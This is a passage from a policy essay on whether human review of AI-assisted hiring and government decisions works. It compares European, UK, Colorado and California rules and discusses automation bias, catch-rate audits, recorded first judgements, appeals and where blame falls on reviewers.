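The presumption of influence fits the experiments, in which seeing a recommendation changed people's decisions even when they often departed from it. The rebuttal fits the evidence less well, because the data analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent had expertise, time and full authority over their choices, and the agent still made most of those choices. An employer with reviewers like these analysts could document most of what the rules require, even if the AI were making most of the decisions.

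According to Staney, one form of evidence an employer can use to show meaningful review is a decision that went against the AI's output. This could do harm, because an employer that needs overrides for its records has a reason to encourage them. If an AI is right in 95 percent of cases and a recruiter overrides five of its recommendations at random, nearly all of those overrides will be mistakes.

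A successful rebuttal also puts the decision outside the law's scope, so the applicant gets no notice that an AI was involved and no right to have the decision reconsidered, even if the AI's score swayed a conscientious manager.

If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, it must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the Act defines more fully than the European laws do. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained, know the output's limitations and main factors, and "not default to the system output". The list does not mention time to review, although the rules on rebuttal do. The employer must finish the review within 45 days and may not use AI to assist with it.

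However, the Act requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce it. Staney adds that employers have 60 days to correct a violation and that the rules were not yet final in early December. Staney also reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Business groups opposed the breadth of the law. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked the state in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law wherever a human "retains full decision authority". But participants in the résumé experiment had that authority and still followed a biased AI.

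Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and had offered businesses only a promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." He asked that businesses have at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final.

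### California and the reviewer who takes a tool out of the law

California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day but start from the opposite assumption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

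A business with such a reviewer owes applicants none of the duties these rules attach to automated decisions. The result is similar in Colorado when an employer rebuts the presumption, but there the law applies by default and the employer has to produce evidence to avoid it.

When California's rules do apply, they generally require a business, as Colorado's do not, to let people opt out of the automated decision in favour of another process or else appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules make an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, as long as the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will presumably claim this exception for their hiring tools.

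### A rejection in 20 seconds

Suppose our recruiter opens an application, sees a match score of 41 out of 100 and rejects the applicant 20 seconds later. She may have read the résumé and noticed that he lacks a licence the job requires, or she may have looked only at the score. The time alone does not show which, because recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment averaged about 20 seconds per application without AI.

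If a reviewer read the résumé, the decision would normally count as hers under the GDPR. If she routinely rejects applicants on the score alone, the decision is solely automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies. The company that supplied the score may also have made an automated decision, if courts extend the SCHUFA reasoning from loans to jobs.

In Britain, whether her involvement was meaningful would depend on the same facts. But even a rejection based only on the score could be lawful, provided it did not rely on sensitive data and her employer offered the Article 22C safeguards.

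From December 2027, a regulator could use the AI Act's oversight rules to examine whether the software allowed effective oversight and whether the employer had trained the reviewer and given her authority. The rules will not determine whether this rejection was valid, and the two-person check would not apply.

Colorado's rules presume that the score influenced the reviewer, whether she read the résumé or saw only the score. If she read the résumé, her employer would need a record of it to rebut that presumption, and might have to argue about whether one missing licence was "substantial information". This can be difficult to prove if she decided quickly, even if her decision was sound. If she saw only the score, the employer cannot rebut the presumption, and the applicant is entitled to the notice and to ask for a review.

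California's rules probably wouldn't cover the tool if she read the résumé and knew how to interpret the score. They would cover it if she rejected the applicant on the score alone, unless the hiring exception applied.

The table shows how each law treats the four premises.

| | Could judge the case alone | Still judges well after seeing the AI | Overrides are mostly right | Has time, information, authority and reason |
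|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence | Assumed | Assumed | Authority and relevant data |
| AI Act | Competence and training | Awareness of automation bias | Assumed | Authority and support |
| UK, with regulator's guidance | Competence | Must weigh the output, not apply it routinely | Assumed | Authority |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Expertise | Independent analysis | Assumed | Time, information and authority |
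| California | Can interpret the output | Must analyse the output and other information | Assumed | Authority |

No law in the table requires testing whether overrides are right, and none directly addresses the reviewer's reasons to override. A recruiter who has a quota of 150 applications an hour, or whose manager questions every override, could have all the authority the law requires and never use it.

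None of these tests depends on whether the applicant deserved the job, either. A reviewer can pass them by being careful, even if he wrongly rejects the applicant because of the AI's error, and can fail them by being careless, even if the rejection is correct. That is defensible in a law about fair procedure, but it makes compliance poor evidence that the review guards against error.

### Proof before adoption

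In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on people to do things the evidence suggested they could not do reliably. He argued that these policies are worse than none, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and to avoid responsibility for it afterwards.

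Green's alternative to oversight by individual reviewers is what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public and its representatives then review that justification, and the agency may proceed only if they approve.

The obvious difficulty is the staff time a test would take. Suppose a benefits agency wants about 100 AI errors in its test, enough to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, the test needs 2,000 claims with known answers. If one group of reviewers checks all of them with the AI and another does so without it, at five minutes a claim, the two groups would spend about 333 hours in total. That is about 8 percent of the time the agency would need to review 50,000 claims once.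 A large agency could spare this time, but a small council could not easily do so for every product it buys. Councils that use the same product could share a test, although their staff and working conditions may differ.

A more serious worry is that the rule would keep bad human decision-making in place. An agency that failed the test would go back to its existing process, which usually nobody has to prove works. The pathologists in the lung cancer trial were poor at catching the model's errors but much more accurate with it than without it, so banning the model until they proved they could catch its errors would have harmed patients.

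The comparison also measures the old process, so an agency whose results improved with the AI could adopt it for that reason, admit that its reviewers are a weak safeguard, and then look for another one. Green's demand for proof is most persuasive when an agency uses human review to justify a risky system.

Public approval is harder to defend as a guarantee of good decisions, because elected officials could feel the same pressure as the bail judges who grew harsher before competitive elections. But someone already makes choices such as how strict a score should be, often without telling the public, and requiring approval would at least make those choices visible. Approval should also expire, because reviewers' behaviour can change as they use the system.

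### Publishing the catch rate

Even an approved system needs checking later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) calls for agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and to monitor over-reliance once it is in use. Agencies could publish the results to give applicants and legislators better evidence than an override rate.

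Publishing the catch rate gives people a reason to raise it. Reviewers who override the AI more often will catch more errors, and an agency could choose test errors that are easy to find. To guard against this, the agency would have to publish the false override rate and the results of reviewers who did not see the AI's recommendations alongside the catch rate, and an outside auditor would have to choose the test cases.

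The auditor's other choices also matter, as Yorke (2026) shows in *Beyond accuracy*. She had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy compared with human coding varied only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But when she kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the accuracy of her standard setup rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, even though its answers hadn't changed. An agency could likewise make a system look more accurate by leaving disputed cases out of the audit.

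Yorke also sent an answer to a hypothetical human reviewer whenever a score extracted from the model fell below 0.99. This rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of answers, depending on the setup. Part of that variation comes from her extraction method, which in some setups could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. This is a good reason to audit the routing too, since reviewers cannot catch errors in answers they never see. Checking whether several versions agree would still miss errors, because all eight versions gave the same wrong topic for 191 questions.

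Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents. They call for testing and oversight but do not consistently require organisations to report on, for example, selective evaluation or how they route cases to reviewers. The EU documents leave suppliers important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough.

In hiring, where the correct decision is seldom known, an employer could instead publish each group's pass rates with and without the AI. Small employers will have too few applicants for this comparison to be very informative.

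### A first judgement on the record

The Colorado attorney general's office published two possible standards in August 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, they differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut the presumption of influence. Under one of them, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer could rely on a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the AI's output.

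Such a record is better evidence than a signed statement that someone reviewed the file. If a recruiter writes "interview" and changes it to "reject" after seeing a low score, the record shows the score's influence. Across many cases, the employer can also use the first judgements to estimate roughly what its staff would decide without the AI, though regular use of the AI may already have changed how they judge.

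The experiments give only weak support for the idea that reviewers make better final decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Judging first also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save, and reviewers may keep a wrong first answer when the AI is right. If the law accepts a recorded first judgment as evidence of meaningful review, a hurried recruiter can enter a careless one on every file and then follow the AI's score.

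A rule that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation would avoid most objections if it covered only a random sample of cases. The employer would lose little time and would still learn how often the AI changes reviewers' minds. For decisions that could do grave harm, such as removing a child from home, requiring a first judgement on every case may be worth the extra time.

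### Appeals that people can use

An appeal can bring in information that neither the AI nor the first reviewer had. An applicant who knows why he was rejected can supply the kind of separate evidence that helped Allegheny County's hotline staff compensate for faulty scores.

*Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, argues that a person needs to be able to identify the grounds of a decision, investigate what may be wrong with them and raise an objection that matters. Kerry Thornhill, the graduate student who wrote it, also wants a record of what the human reviewer actually considered.

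The August draft of Colorado's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required a rejection notice to describe the role of any human reviewer as well as the AI's, for instance that the employer gave the AI's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The notice could not just cite "internal standards or policies", and if a score was a main reason for the rejection, the notice had to disclose it. But the Act itself gives a right to correct only the factual data behind a score or prediction, not the score or prediction itself.

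Appeals help few of the people who need them. If a system and its reviewers wrongly reject 100 applicants, ten appeal and a second reviewer corrects six of those decisions, 94 wrongful rejections still stand. People with little time, poor English or no idea that anything went wrong are the least likely to appeal, and many of those accused of fraud by Michigan's MIDAS system were in this position. Nobody appeals against a wrongful pass, and a single applicant can rarely tell that a system is biased against their group.

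This makes appeals a poor replacement for review before the decision, but the work they require depends on how many people appeal. They can also help people who never appeal, if the organisation treats each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault and looks for similar cases. Colorado's requirement that employers keep records for three years would make that search easier.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

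Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue for supporting the skills of the people who oversee AI. The other proposals depend on these skills, because an appeal, a first judgement or a second signature is worth little if the person responsible can no longer judge the case. Spatola similarly recommends that agencies train staff in how they make decisions with AI, not only in how to operate it.

The doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong AI advice after a short training course, so an employer has no reason to think that a training certificate solves the problem.

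Teaching reviewers about the subject matter of their cases, such as the accounting rules that people checking emissions figures got wrong, may work better than teaching them about AI. An organisation could also have its reviewers do some cases without AI to keep in practice. Decisions on those cases would be slower and sometimes worse, but the organisation would find out whether its reviewers' unaided judgement was declining, which it needs to know anyway.

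This stops being worthwhile if the AI becomes so much better than any affordable reviewer that trained people would only add mistaken overrides. Some skill would still be useful for noticing when the system has broken down, but a small group of specialists could do that.

### When a person is owed a human judge

Some people hold that someone facing jail, dismissal or the loss of a child is owed the judgement of another human being, even if a machine would be right more often. On this view, how often reviewers catch errors is irrelevant to whether human review should be required, just as nobody abolishes jury trials because a statistical model predicts guilt more accurately.

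Accuracy statistics cannot refute this view, but they can show whom it harms and how much. If human judges needlessly jail ten more defendants in every 1,000 than an algorithm would, those ten people lose their freedom because of the principle. Someone's willingness to accept that risk for himself does not automatically entitle him to accept it for them. One possible answer is to let each person choose, as California's opt-out does. That works best when one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When applicants compete for one job, an applicant who chooses a human assessor may affect the others' chances as well as his own.

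The view that people are owed human judgement does not justify nominal review either. A reviewer who approves a score without reading the file has not exercised judgement, even if the score is accurate. People who hold this view therefore have reason to want evidence on whether reviewers exercise judgement, but not to treat accuracy as the final test.

### Who takes the blame

Poor human review can also harm the reviewer. M.C. Elish developed her idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, control was spread across machines, designers and managers, but the public blamed the operators present at the time.

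A later case shows how criminal liability can fall on the person supervising an automated system rather than the company running it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's emergency braking had been switched off while the computer was in control, and that the system was not designed to alert the driver when emergency braking was needed. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but her role was also to make up for weaknesses that others had built into the system.

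In screening, the reviewer's name is on the refusal, but the people who chose the threshold, the software and the hourly quota are not named. Some of the proposals above could make this worse. If an employer in Colorado needs evidence that a recruiter judged independently, it may simply have her tick a box on every file saying she did. The ticked box would help the employer show the regulator that it complied, but if the rejection turned out to be discriminatory, it would also be evidence against the recruiter.

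Regulators can reduce the risk by giving little weight to such statements and asking instead about workloads, the information on the screen and what happened to staff who disagreed with the system. The employer controls all of these, so it should bear most of the liability. Publishing catch rates by team rather than by individual would also help.

Freeing reviewers from all responsibility would leave them with even less reason to check. But an employer that gives a recruiter time to read a résumé can hold her responsible for not opening it, without blaming her for missing a bias visible only across a thousand other applications.
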